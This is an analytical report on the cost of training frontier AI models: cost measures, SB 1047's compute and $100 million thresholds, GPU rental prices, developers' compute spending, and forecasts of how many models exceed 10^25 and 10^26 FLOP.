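The acquisition cost of a training run is the purchase price of the whole cluster. The amortised cost is the part of the cluster's value that the run uses up, plus electricity. A developer that rents pays the cloud price, the hourly rent per chip multiplied by the number of chip-hours. The development cost also includes the experiments and failed attempts before the final run, and the pay of the research staff.

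Cottier and colleagues put GPT-4's amortised cost at $40 million and its acquisition cost at $800 million. Their estimates based on cloud prices were about twice as high as the amortised ones on average, which would mean around $80 million for GPT-4. They estimated that hardware cost $90 million over the model's whole development. Hardware made up 47% to 64% of development costs in the four models they studied closely, so the total development cost of GPT-4 was probably between $140 million and $190 million.

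| Measure | GPT-4 | Above $100 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Amortised hardware and energy, final run | $40 million | No |
| Cloud rental, final run | About $80 million | No |
| Full development, with experiments and staff | About $140–190 million | Yes |
| Acquisition of the cluster | $800 million | Yes |

The gap between $40 million and $800 million comes from depreciation. Cottier and colleagues assume that hardware loses value as fast as newer chips improve on it, which leaves a chip worth about 72% of its price after a year. Their formula for the hardware part of the amortised cost is:

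A ≈ V × (H / 8,760) × 0.32

V is the value of one chip at the start of the run, including its share of the server and network. H is the number of chip-hours, 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.32 is the yearly rate at which chips lose value. A cluster that cost $800 million would be worth about $420 million after two years. A three-month run starting then would use up 8% of that value, or $34 million. Adding electricity brings the total close to the GPT-4 estimate.

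The same formula gives an hourly cost to compare with rental prices. Epoch AI prices an H100 at $28,000 in 2024. The paper's allowances for the rest of the server and the network raise that to about $56,000, so depreciation on a new chip is about $2.08 an hour, excluding electricity.

With 90% confidence, the true amortised cost of training a model on Nvidia-type chips is between 0.3 and 4 times these estimates. For GPT-4 that means $12 million to $160 million, so outsiders could not be sure whether it had passed $100 million even if a rule specified amortised cost. The cost of Google's training runs is even harder to estimate because Google did not sell its own chips, called TPUs, until recently. Cottier and colleagues valued a fourth-generation TPU at about $5,200, midway (on a log scale) between a manufacturing cost of $2,200 and the $12,100 that a comparable chip would have sold for.

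The researchers could check their method against only two models. Meta's training log for OPT-175B, its attempt to replicate GPT-3, implies a cost of $1.98 million. The cloud method gave $1.5 million and the amortised method $0.7 million. For BLOOM, an open model of similar size, the project's budget and energy records suggest about $1.2 million, which falls between the amortised estimate of $0.8 million and the cloud estimate of $2 million.

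### How costs have grown

The growth rate is more certain than the individual cost figures because a bias that affects all models equally cancels out. Cottier and colleagues now estimate that amortised cost grew 2.4-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9, based on 41 models released up to the end of 2023. The estimate is 2.5-fold using either cloud prices or acquisition costs. Excluding TPU-trained models makes a bigger difference, raising the growth in amortised cost to about threefold a year.

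If the cost of the most expensive training run grows by a factor of 2.4 a year from GPT-4's $40 million, it will pass $1 billion by the start of 2027, matching the paper's forecast. The low and high ends of the growth rate's interval give costs of about $560 million and $2.3 billion at that date.

Staff accounted for 29% to 49% of development cost in the four models, and energy for only 2% to 6%. The original summary of *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) gave a slightly wider range for hardware, 47% to 67%. Much of the staff cost is equity, which is hard to value. Without equity, staff accounted for 19% to 33%. A cost threshold that included staff costs would therefore need a rule for valuing the equity of a private start-up.

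Experiments are a bigger problem for such a rule. Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as its final run, with a median of 2.2. Company accounts suggest a larger multiple. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. The shares were 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they listed on the stock exchange. These totals include basic research and unreleased models, so they can't be attributed to any single model. But if a rule counted all of this spending, a developer would reach a $100 million threshold when its final runs had cost only $10 million to $23 million.

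The most expensive run with a detailed public estimate is xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. Epoch calculated the cost in two ways, one based on rental prices of $1.90 to $2.20 per H100-hour and the other on depreciation and electricity. If the cost of the most expensive run had grown 2.4 times a year since GPT-4, it would have been about $310 million by that date, so Grok 4 cost more than the trend implied.

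The highest public cost estimate has barely changed since then. Poleg's chart of Epoch AI's estimates on the website *Old/New* shows that, as of July 2026, the costliest run cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's. Grok 4 alone would account for about that increase, and its cost is well below $1 billion. A costlier run may exist without an estimate, since Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that developers of the most capable systems increasingly withhold parameter counts and dataset sizes.

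### What 10^26 FLOP costs

SB 1047 avoided most of these accounting questions by using market prices instead of what the developer paid. The July 2024 text, quoted by the law firm Orrick (2024), values the compute at "the average market prices of cloud compute at the start of training", as the developer reasonably assesses them. This excludes staff, experiments and the purchase price of the cluster. Google would have had to value its TPU time at market rental prices, even though it makes the chips for much less.

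Applying the test requires knowing how many chip-hours a run takes. At 40% utilisation, an H100 performs 1.42 × 10^18 operations an hour with 16-bit numbers, so 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that costs $140 million. The cost falls to $100 million if the price is $1.42.

Using 8-bit numbers doubles the chip's peak speed. If utilisation stays at 40%, the run needs 35 million chip-hours and costs $70 million. The real saving is usually smaller. Denain and Wu assumed a peak speed only about 1.5 times higher when they estimated the cost of a MiniMax model trained with 8-bit numbers. At that speed, 10^26 FLOP would cost about $92 million.

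Actual rents vary far more than this. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) tracks the price of one-year H100 contracts through a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers. The firm also publishes a broader hourly index, which blends contracts with posted prices and gives the largest cloud companies extra weight, as SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* explains. For posted prices alone, IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) collected the extremes of the market in July 2026, and a separate IntuitionLabs article checked providers' own price lists on 10 October 2026. At 40% utilisation, these prices give the following costs for 10^26 FLOP:

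| Price basis | Per H100-hour | Cost, 16-bit | Cost, 8-bit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest marketplace, July 2026 | $1.38 | $97 million | $48 million | IntuitionLabs |
| One-year contract, October 2025 | $1.70 | $119 million | $60 million | SemiAnalysis |
| One-year contract, March 2026 | $2.35 | $165 million | $83 million | SemiAnalysis |
| Composite index, March 2026 | $2.80 | $197 million | $98 million | SemiAnalysis |
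| Lambda and Runpod list price, October 2026 | $3.99 | $280 million | $140 million | IntuitionLabs |
| Amazon on-demand, October 2026 | $6.88 | $483 million | $242 million | IntuitionLabs |
| Dearest large cloud company, July 2026 | $12.29 | $863 million | $431 million | IntuitionLabs |

All seven are market prices of cloud compute, and the bill does not specify which of them to average. Most capacity is rented on contracts of six months or longer, according to SemiAnalysis, at privately negotiated prices that are rarely published. A developer training a very large model could reasonably argue that contract prices should be used, since nobody rents 70 million chip-hours on demand. A regulator without access to the contracts could check the developer's prices only against posted prices, which are often much higher.

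The average also depends on which chips it includes. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) gives a median on-demand price of $5.45 an hour for chips released since 2024, and $1.60 for a group of somewhat older chips that includes the H100. Comparing hourly prices across generations is misleading because a newer chip does more work per hour.

The start date also matters, because the test uses the price at the start of training. A run of just over 10^26 FLOP at 50% utilisation needs 56 million chip-hours. At the October 2025 contract price, it would have cost $95 million, too little for the bill to cover it. If the same run had started in March 2026, it would have cost $132 million and been covered.

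Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4, $490 million for about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, imply a cost of $98 million per 10^26 FLOP, just under the $100 million threshold. This is less than the $140 million calculated above, at nearly the same rent, because the implied utilisation is higher. Performing 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 246 million chip-hours implies about 57% utilisation, measured against the 16-bit peak speed, which is high for a large run. Some of the training may have used 8-bit numbers, or one of the two estimates may be off.

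Reinforcement learning raises the cost per operation. The model generates answers for much of that stage, which uses the chips less fully than pre-training does. Denain and Wu assume 5% to 20% utilisation in their main text and even less in their appendix. At 10% utilisation, 10^26 FLOP would take 281 million H100-hours and cost $562 million at $2 an hour, and $100 million would buy only 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. As developers put more of their compute into reinforcement learning, their training runs will pass a given cost threshold with fewer operations.

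### Requiring both tests

Because SB 1047 required both tests, whichever threshold was harder to reach decided the matter. If F is the number of operations that a dollar buys, the smallest covered run is:

C = the larger of 10^26 and $100 million × F

At $2 an hour and 40% utilisation, $100 million buys 7.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Any run above 10^26 then costs more than $100 million anyway, and the money test changes nothing. As chips improve, F rises. If price-performance grows 1.3 times a year, the older of the two estimates in the previous section, the price of 10^26 FLOP falls from $140 million to $100 million in ln(1.4)/ln(1.3) = 1.28 years, or about 15 months. At the newer estimate of 1.49 times a year, it takes ten months. From then on the money test decides, and the compute a developer can use without being covered goes up every year:

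| Years after the start | Smallest covered run, growth of 1.3 a year | Smallest covered run, growth of 1.49 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| 3 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 2.4 × 10^26 |
| 5 | 2.6 × 10^26 | 5.2 × 10^26 |

In the last row, at the faster rate, a run the size of Grok 4 would fall just outside the bill. SB 1047 also tied the $100 million threshold to California's consumer price index from 2026, so at 3% inflation it would have reached $116 million after five years. If a rule instead required a run to meet only one of the two tests, the cost test would cover no additional runs once compute got cheap enough.

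The smooth rise in the table holds only if rental prices fall as fast as the cost of buying computation, and since late 2025 they have not. Epoch AI's figure of 49% a year is the growth in how much computation a dollar buys in new chips. SB 1047 used rental prices, which also depend on demand for existing chips. The typical one-year H100 contract cost $2.20 to $2.50 an hour in the second quarter of 2024, when legislators were amending the bill. It fell to $1.45 to $1.95 by October 2025 and rose to $2.10 to $2.70 by April 2026, according to SemiAnalysis. Between October and March, the amount of H100 compute that $100 million could rent dropped from 8.4 × 10^25 to 6.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

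Rents kept rising through the year, and by late October 2026 they were 35% higher than in January for the H100 and 120% higher for the newer B200, according to figures from the data firm Ornn in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Digital Citizen reports a smaller rise for the B200, from just under $5 an hour to between $5.50 and $5.80, with the H100 approaching $3. At those prices a B200 costs about twice as much per hour as an H100 and is about 2.3 times as fast, so renting the newer chip makes 10^26 FLOP only slightly cheaper, and most of the gain from the new generation has gone to the chips' owners. A developer that bought its own Blackwell cluster would have had lower costs, but the bill would still have valued its compute at market rents.

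### The argument over the amendment

An earlier version of SB 1047 had no cost threshold. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model likely to be as capable as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Legislators deleted the clause on equivalent capability and added the $100 million requirement in the same round of amendments.

The blogger thezvi, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, called this "The Big Flip" and objected that the law would now weaken over time instead of growing stricter. Cheaper compute would let developers use more operations without being covered, and better algorithms would make those uncovered models more capable. He expected 10^26 FLOP to cost less than $100 million before the end of 2024, and cited a rough calculation by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark that it already cost $70 million, or $110 million on older A100 chips.

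That forecast looks premature for ordinary 16-bit training. One-year H100 contracts cost $1.90 to $2.10 an hour in the last quarter of 2024, which puts the cost of the run at $133 million to $147 million, assuming 40% utilisation. Clark's $70 million corresponds to a rental price of about $1 an hour, or to 8-bit training at $2 an hour. If Epoch AI's estimates for Grok 4 are right, the same amount of compute cost about $100 million by 2025.

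The case for the amendment is that it spares small developers without exempting the leading companies, and thezvi concedes much of it. He wrote that after the change, nobody could honestly claim that the bill threatened academics or small businesses. He also expected the largest models to cost far more than $100 million before long. A developer spending less would be behind them, and under the earlier text it could probably have claimed an exemption for models that pose no new hazard. Belfield (2024) wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that compute thresholds in general are meant to rise over time, so that only a few frontier systems face extra scrutiny. A cost test raises the compute threshold without further legislation, though only as fast as compute gets cheaper.

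How much the money test weakened the bill depends on which models one worries about. It matters little to someone who expects dangerous abilities to appear first in the largest models, because those soon outgrow the models it exempts. Suppose the largest run starts at 10^26 FLOP and grows fivefold a year while price-performance grows 1.3 times. After three years, the largest run uses 1.25 × 10^28 FLOP and the smallest covered run uses 1.6 × 10^26. The money test then exempts only models trained with between 1.0 and 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, at most about 1/80 of the largest run's compute. If the largest runs grow only 2.5 times a year, the exempt models still use at most about a tenth of the largest run's compute.

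For someone worried about any model that reaches a given level of ability, deleting the capability clause weakened the bill more than adding the money test did. Suppose better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. After three years, a developer could match a 2024 model trained with 10^26 FLOP using only 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP, and the original bill would have covered the new model. Under the amended bill, a developer could use up to 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP without being covered. Deleting the clause raises the limit by a factor of eight, and the money test raises it by a further factor of 1.6.

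The July text did provide a way to correct this. According to Orrick, a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, could have raised or lowered the thresholds from 2027, and it would have had to review the definition every year. Developers would have had to watch the agency's decisions as well as the rental market to know whether a planned run was covered.

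## What does industry spending imply for the size of training runs?

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on data centres, chips and other long-lived assets in 2026. That is more than 5,000 times the cost of a 10^26 FLOP training run at $2 per H100-hour. Most of the money pays for buildings, computing for other companies, running models for users, and experiments, so very little goes to the final training run of any one model. But the richest developers could train a model past 10^26 FLOP in 100 days by allocating less than 5% of their chips to it.

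### Money spent, planned and reported

The most reliable figures are for spending that companies have already reported. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon had capital expenditure (capex) of about $410 billion in 2025, according to a Financial Times count that Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts capex by the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, at $140.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025 and $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026. At the first-quarter rate, a full year's capex would be about $624 billion, so the companies will have to spend faster to meet their plans.

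The $725 billion is planned spending as of the first-quarter earnings reports. Amazon later raised its 2026 plan to about $220 billion (Fortune, *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*, 2026). Alphabet raised its plan to $195–205 billion (SiliconANGLE, *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again*, 2026). Some of the hyperscalers' capex goes to data centre leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems (Axios, *AI's compute wars*, 2026).

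Cloud companies own most of the chips, while Anthropic and OpenAI mainly rent theirs. Anthropic's accounts became public in autumn 2026, when it filed to list on the stock exchange. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in the whole of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. This spending grew about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that the expense for the first nine months of 2026 was $14.4 billion, or 329%, higher than a year earlier. That implies a nine-month total of about $18.8 billion, over half of it in the third quarter.

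Compute grew more slowly than that bill. In its filing, Anthropic attributes $5.0 billion of the third-quarter cost to short-term contracts, which cost "significantly more" than comparable multi-year ones (reported in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). About half the quarter's spending therefore bought less compute per dollar than usual. Compute costs rose to 58% of revenue in the same quarter (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*).

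The filing also lists about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Anthropic will pay for these over roughly two decades, so the total can't be compared with a year's spending. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware) estimates that the five largest deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity.

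OpenAI's budget is less certain. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The figure for 2025, about $16 billion, comes from media reports. OpenAI itself has disclosed the power capacity of the data centres it rents, which grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. This capacity therefore tripled each year, while the computing power it supported grew about fourfold each year because newer chips do more work per watt.

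Only projections are available for later years. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) converts OpenAI's internal forecast of its compute spending to 2030, as reported in the press, into FLOP. On that forecast, OpenAI's compute would keep growing at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

### From capex to one developer's chips

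Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run, and that servers make up 60% of the total cost of ownership. The $410 billion that the four companies spent in 2025 would therefore pay for at most 11 such sites, with roughly $250 billion going to servers. Both figures are too high, because these companies also buy ordinary servers and offices, and Amazon builds warehouses.

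AI chips go into operation some time after they are sold. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips with the combined peak speed of 20 million H100s. If the delay is three months, about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at that date, and if it is six months, about 12 million. CoreWeave, a cloud company, needed about three months to install its hardware in May 2025 but only weeks by the end of the year. Developers also have to commit to capacity well in advance. Anthropic buys it 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware, which means that much of 2026 capex will affect only models released in 2027 or later.

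No developer has more than a modest share of the operating chips. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 10% to 15% of the world total. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* derives this estimate from OpenAI's disclosed power capacity and the specifications of its chips. Anthropic probably had a million or more, and xAI, now part of SpaceX, had 600,000 to 700,000.

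Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but roughly half of its machine-learning capacity served its cloud business. The rest was split between Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, and search, advertising and other products. Epoch AI estimates DeepMind's capacity at between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Meta similarly divides its compute between its AI laboratory and the systems that choose posts and advertisements for its users. The five richest developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. Much of the remainder likely went to smaller AI companies, image and video generators, and recommendation systems.

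### How developers divide their compute

The most detailed public breakdown of a leading developer's compute spending is still Epoch AI's study of OpenAI in 2024. It draws on documents that OpenAI gave investors in September 2024 and journalists later saw, so the figures for the last quarter are projections. OpenAI expected to spend $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference, which means running finished models for users. It also recorded $1 billion for research compute, a cost it spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed a two-year spread, which puts the research compute bought in 2024 at $2 billion and total compute spending on research and development (R&D) at $5 billion.

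The analysts then estimated the cost of the final training run for each model that OpenAI released or announced between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. The largest was GPT-4.5, for which they assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives a cost of about $400 million. GPT-4o was far smaller, at 1 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP. For the early reasoning models, the analysts added 1% to 30% of the base model's compute.

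All the final runs together cost about $480 million, which is roughly 10% of R&D spending, as mentioned in the previous section, and about 7% of OpenAI's total compute spending that year. Most of the other $4.5 billion in R&D went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. The assumption about research compute doesn't affect the R&D share much, since final runs would be 12% of R&D if OpenAI spread the cost of that compute over one year and 8% if it spread the cost over three.

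Final training runs account for a larger share of a company's computing operations than of its spending. Denain and Wu point out that experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, because jobs fail and researchers stop to fix errors. If experiments run at 20% utilisation and final runs at 40%, a final run that takes 9.6% of the money performs about 17% of the operations. Multiplying a company's total FLOP by the 10% of spending that goes to final runs will therefore underestimate their compute.

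Anthropic's filing gives a newer breakdown, though a coarser one. Tom's Hardware used it to compare the first halves of two years:

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

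Serving paying customers took at most 44% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2025 and at most 27% a year later, even though its revenue had risen fourteenfold. The share for training, research and internal use rose from about half to two-thirds. Anthropic treats its compute as one shared pool and doesn't disclose how it divides the $5.93 billion, so the size of its final training runs is unknown.

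If final runs took the same share of the $5.93 billion as at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax, roughly 10% to 23%, they cost about $570 million to $1.34 billion. At the H100 cost of $140 million per 10^26 FLOP, that would buy 4 × 10^26 to 10 × 10^26 FLOP in half a year, though Anthropic also uses Google's and Amazon's chips, whose cost per operation may differ. A single model trained with all of it would be well above the American threshold. If six models shared it equally, each would get between 0.7 × 10^26 and 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, so some or all of them could be below the threshold. A company could therefore spend almost $9 billion on compute in six months and still train most of its models with less than 10^26 FLOP.

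### The chain in numbers

If OpenAI had divided its end-of-2025 capacity in the same proportions as its 2024 spending, the calculation would be as follows:

| Step | Assumption | H100-equivalents left |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 | | 20 million |
| Chips in operation | Three-month delay | 16 million |
| OpenAI's chips | About 11% of those operating | 1.7 million |
| OpenAI's R&D | 74% of its compute | 1.25 million |
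| All its final runs | 9.6% of R&D | 120,000 |
| Its largest final run | 80% of final runs, about GPT-4.5's share | 96,000 |

The last row is about 0.5% of the first. At 40% utilisation, 96,000 H100-equivalents perform 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, more than twice the estimate for Grok 4, the largest known run. If OpenAI instead divided the 120,000 chips equally among 15 models, each would get about 10^26 FLOP.

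Estimates based on spending are similar. If final runs took 7% of the $16 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on compute in 2025, they cost about $1.1 billion, enough for 8 × 10^26 FLOP at $140 million per 10^26 FLOP. If the largest model accounted for 80% of that, its final run used about 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The total is lower than in the table because OpenAI had far fewer chips for most of 2025 than at the end of the year. If the $50 billion planned for 2026 is spent in the same proportions, the largest run would use about 2 × 10^27 FLOP.

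The weakest assumption is that these proportions stay the same. They come from one company in one year, and that year was unusual because OpenAI put most of its spending on final training runs into a single very large model, GPT-4.5.

### What the largest site could do

If a developer took over the largest operating data centre and used every chip for one training run, the size of that run would be an upper bound that doesn't depend on how developers divide their compute. In September 2026 the largest site was xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with a capacity of about 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

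Dividing the site's power by the power each chip needs gives the number of chips. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts supported about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 1.12 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment. At that ratio, Colossus 2 could run about 846,000 H100-equivalents. With a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s each, 40% utilisation and a run of 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the total is:

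C = 846,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 2.9 × 10^27 FLOP

That is 29 times the American threshold and 290 times the European one. The site would pass 10^26 FLOP after about three and a half days and 10^25 after about eight hours. Other plausible assumptions change the total by a factor of a few:

| Assumption changed | Total in 100 days | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 × 10^27 FLOP | 3.5 days |
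| 8-bit numbers, 1.5 times the speed | 4.3 × 10^27 FLOP | 2.3 days |
| 20% utilisation, or half the site | 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP | 7 days |
| 10% utilisation, as in reinforcement learning | 7.2 × 10^26 FLOP | 14 days |
| 1.4 million H100-equivalents, xAI's expansion target | 4.8 × 10^27 FLOP | 2.1 days |

In practice, xAI can't use the whole site for one run because it has agreed to rent part of it, and all of the older Colossus 1, to Anthropic. Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year for both, according to Epoch AI. A developer could exceed the single-site limit by linking several data centres or training for longer than 100 days.

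The historical trend of fivefold growth implied a training run of roughly 3 × 10^27 FLOP for September 2026. By this bound, completing that run in 100 days with 16-bit numbers would require all of Colossus 2. The run would also have had to start months before the release date, when the site was probably smaller. The long gap since Grok 4 is therefore less surprising than the growth in industry spending would suggest.

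Reaching 10^26 FLOP is much easier. A 100-day run needs about 29,000 H100-equivalents, which draw 33 megawatts. That was 1.7% of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025, about 3% of Anthropic's and between 4% and 5% of xAI's. A lack of hardware no longer keeps companies of this size below the American threshold. If one of their models was trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, the developer decided that the chips were more useful for other work.

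Smaller developers don't have that choice. MiniMax spent $141 million on R&D compute in the year to September 2025, and Z.ai spent $216 million in the year to June 2025, according to Denain and Wu. One run at the 10^26 FLOP threshold, at $140 million, would have used nearly all of MiniMax's R&D compute budget and about two-thirds of Z.ai's.

### Larger runs or other uses

Forecasters who expect much larger runs assume that developers will keep spending a similar share of a growing budget on them. In the median scenario of Epoch AI's 2025 projection, investment in the largest training cluster keeps growing at its historical rate and reaches $200 billion by 2030. In the conservative scenario, developers finish the clusters already under construction, find AI progress disappointing, and stop at about $30 billion. A cluster filling a one-gigawatt site would already cost close to that, since the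 whole site costs $38 billion.

Revenue and chip supply have both grown quickly since the projection. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, according to Epoch AI (2026), and much of that can pay for compute. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, more computing power than OpenAI had in total at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

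But a growing budget doesn't have to produce a larger final run. OpenAI's R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, while its flagship model went from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, which used less training compute. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably spent more in total on developing GPT-5, including experiments. Scaling up the new post-training methods on a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more time and compute, and OpenAI faced pressure from competitors. Epoch AI expected the next flagship to use more training compute than GPT-4.5 once OpenAI had learned how to scale post-training.

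This case doesn't fit well with models that treat training compute as a fixed share of R&D. Whitfill and colleagues make that simplification in their main analysis. They estimated OpenAI's R&D compute for 2018 to 2025 from tax filings and Epoch AI's data, and found roughly steady exponential growth. The simplification may be reasonable over seven years, since the largest runs and the budgets both grew several-fold a year. But final-run compute can fall from one model to the next while the budget nearly doubles.

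Demand from users could take much of the new capacity. In an analysis that Epoch AI labels informal, its researchers estimate that the number of tokens the world's chips can serve is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand is growing about tenfold. Anthropic says it has consistently had more demand than compute. Yet in the first half of 2026 it gave R&D and internal use a larger share of its compute than a year earlier, so customers had not crowded out research. At Anthropic, at least, final training runs compete mainly with other uses inside the company.

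One of these is the company's own use of its models. Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that the value of Anthropic's internal use of Claude, at customer prices, rose more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. List prices overstate Anthropic's computing costs, but the growth is very fast even from a small base. Anthropic uses Claude to run experiments, write code, carry out safety audits, and generate and process training data. Under the European Commission's guidelines, only generating training data would normally count towards a new model's compute, so a company can spend heavily on developing a model without bringing it much closer to a threshold.

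Reinforcement learning counts toward the legal threshold, but at 10% utilisation a dollar buys only a quarter as many operations as it does in pre-training at 40%. A developer that moves its budget from pre-training to reinforcement learning can therefore spend more on each model while the number of operations that count falls. This won't keep it below 10^26 operations for long, because $1 billion is enough to pass the threshold even at 10% utilisation.

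Public evidence since mid-2025 is consistent with the view that most of the new money has gone to uses other than the largest training runs. Grok 4 is still the largest known run, even though OpenAI planned to triple its compute spending in 2026 and Anthropic's was growing even faster. This evidence is weak, since a larger run could have gone uncounted.

Changing course also takes a smaller share of a developer's compute budget each year. GPT-4.5's final run took about 6% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. A run of the same size at the same price would take less than 1% of the $50 billion planned for 2026, and one ten times larger, at about 2 × 10^27 FLOP, would take 8%. OpenAI could therefore train a model at 20 times the American threshold by giving its largest run a slightly bigger share of its compute budget than in 2024.

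## How many models are forecast to cross the thresholds, and when?

The two main forecasts, both from spring 2025, put the number of AI models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at roughly 80 to 140 by the end of 2028. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, expect 81 (90% interval 45 to 148), and 165 above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP (103 to 306). Epoch AI projects 80 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2028 and 235 by the start of 2030. If the count grows by the same factor in 2028 and 2029, it will be about 140 at the end of 2028.

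Kumar and Manning give their counts as of the end of each year, and Epoch AI gives its counts as of the start, so their figures for the same year are twelve months apart. Kumar and Manning start with the compute used for all AI work and divide it among models, while Epoch AI starts with the largest training run and works out how many models lie below it.

### Dividing total compute among models

Kumar, of the University of Edinburgh, and Manning, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, assume that total AI compute grows by a factor of 4.1 a year. This is a weighted mean of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, with most of the weight on the lower one. Over three years, the lower rate would multiply compute by 39 and the higher one by 250.

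The forecast allocates 40% of this compute, and 30% in later years, to training the models that developers release. To split that amount among individual models, Kumar and Manning need the largest run's share of it. Historically, that share ranged from 5% to 50%. For 2025 to 2028, they draw it at random from a log-normal distribution over the same range, which makes values near the middle (about 16% on a logarithmic scale) most likely.

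The remaining input is a scaling exponent between 0.9 and 1.1, which describes how compute is spread over the models below the largest. If M is the compute of the largest run and k is the exponent, the share that goes to models smaller than m is roughly:

share below m = (m / M)^k

With k = 1, models smaller than a tenth of the largest run, M, together use 10% of the compute, and those smaller than a hundredth use 1%. That leaves 90% for models between M/10 and M, and 9% for those between M/100 and M/10. The lower band gets a tenth as much compute, but its models are ten times smaller, so both bands contain about the same number of models.

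### Fixed and moving thresholds

Suppose every tenfold band of training compute contains 15 new models a year and the largest run grows tenfold each year. In the first year the largest run uses 10^27 FLOP, so one band lies above a fixed threshold of 10^26 and 15 new models cross it. A year later the largest run uses 10^28 FLOP, two bands lie above the threshold, and 30 new models cross it. In the third year 45 cross it, so the running total goes from 15 to 45 to 90. A threshold set at one-tenth of the largest run always has one band above it, so it covers 15 new models every year.

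Real growth is slower than tenfold, but the same reasoning applies. With k = 1, the number of new models above a threshold T in one year is approximately:

N = (1/s) × ln(M/T)

Here s is the largest run's share of the compute used to train released models. If s is 16%, 1/s is about 6.3. If M grows 4.1 times a year, ln(M/T) rises by 1.41 each year, so each year brings about nine more new models than the year before. The table assumes that the largest run of 2025 used 3 × 10^26 FLOP, slightly less than Epoch AI's estimates for Grok-3.

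| Year | Largest run (FLOP) | New models above 10^25 | New models above 10^26 | Running total above 10^26 | New models above a tenth of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 3.0 × 10^26 | 22 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| 2026 | 1.2 × 10^27 | 30 | 16 | 23 | 15 |
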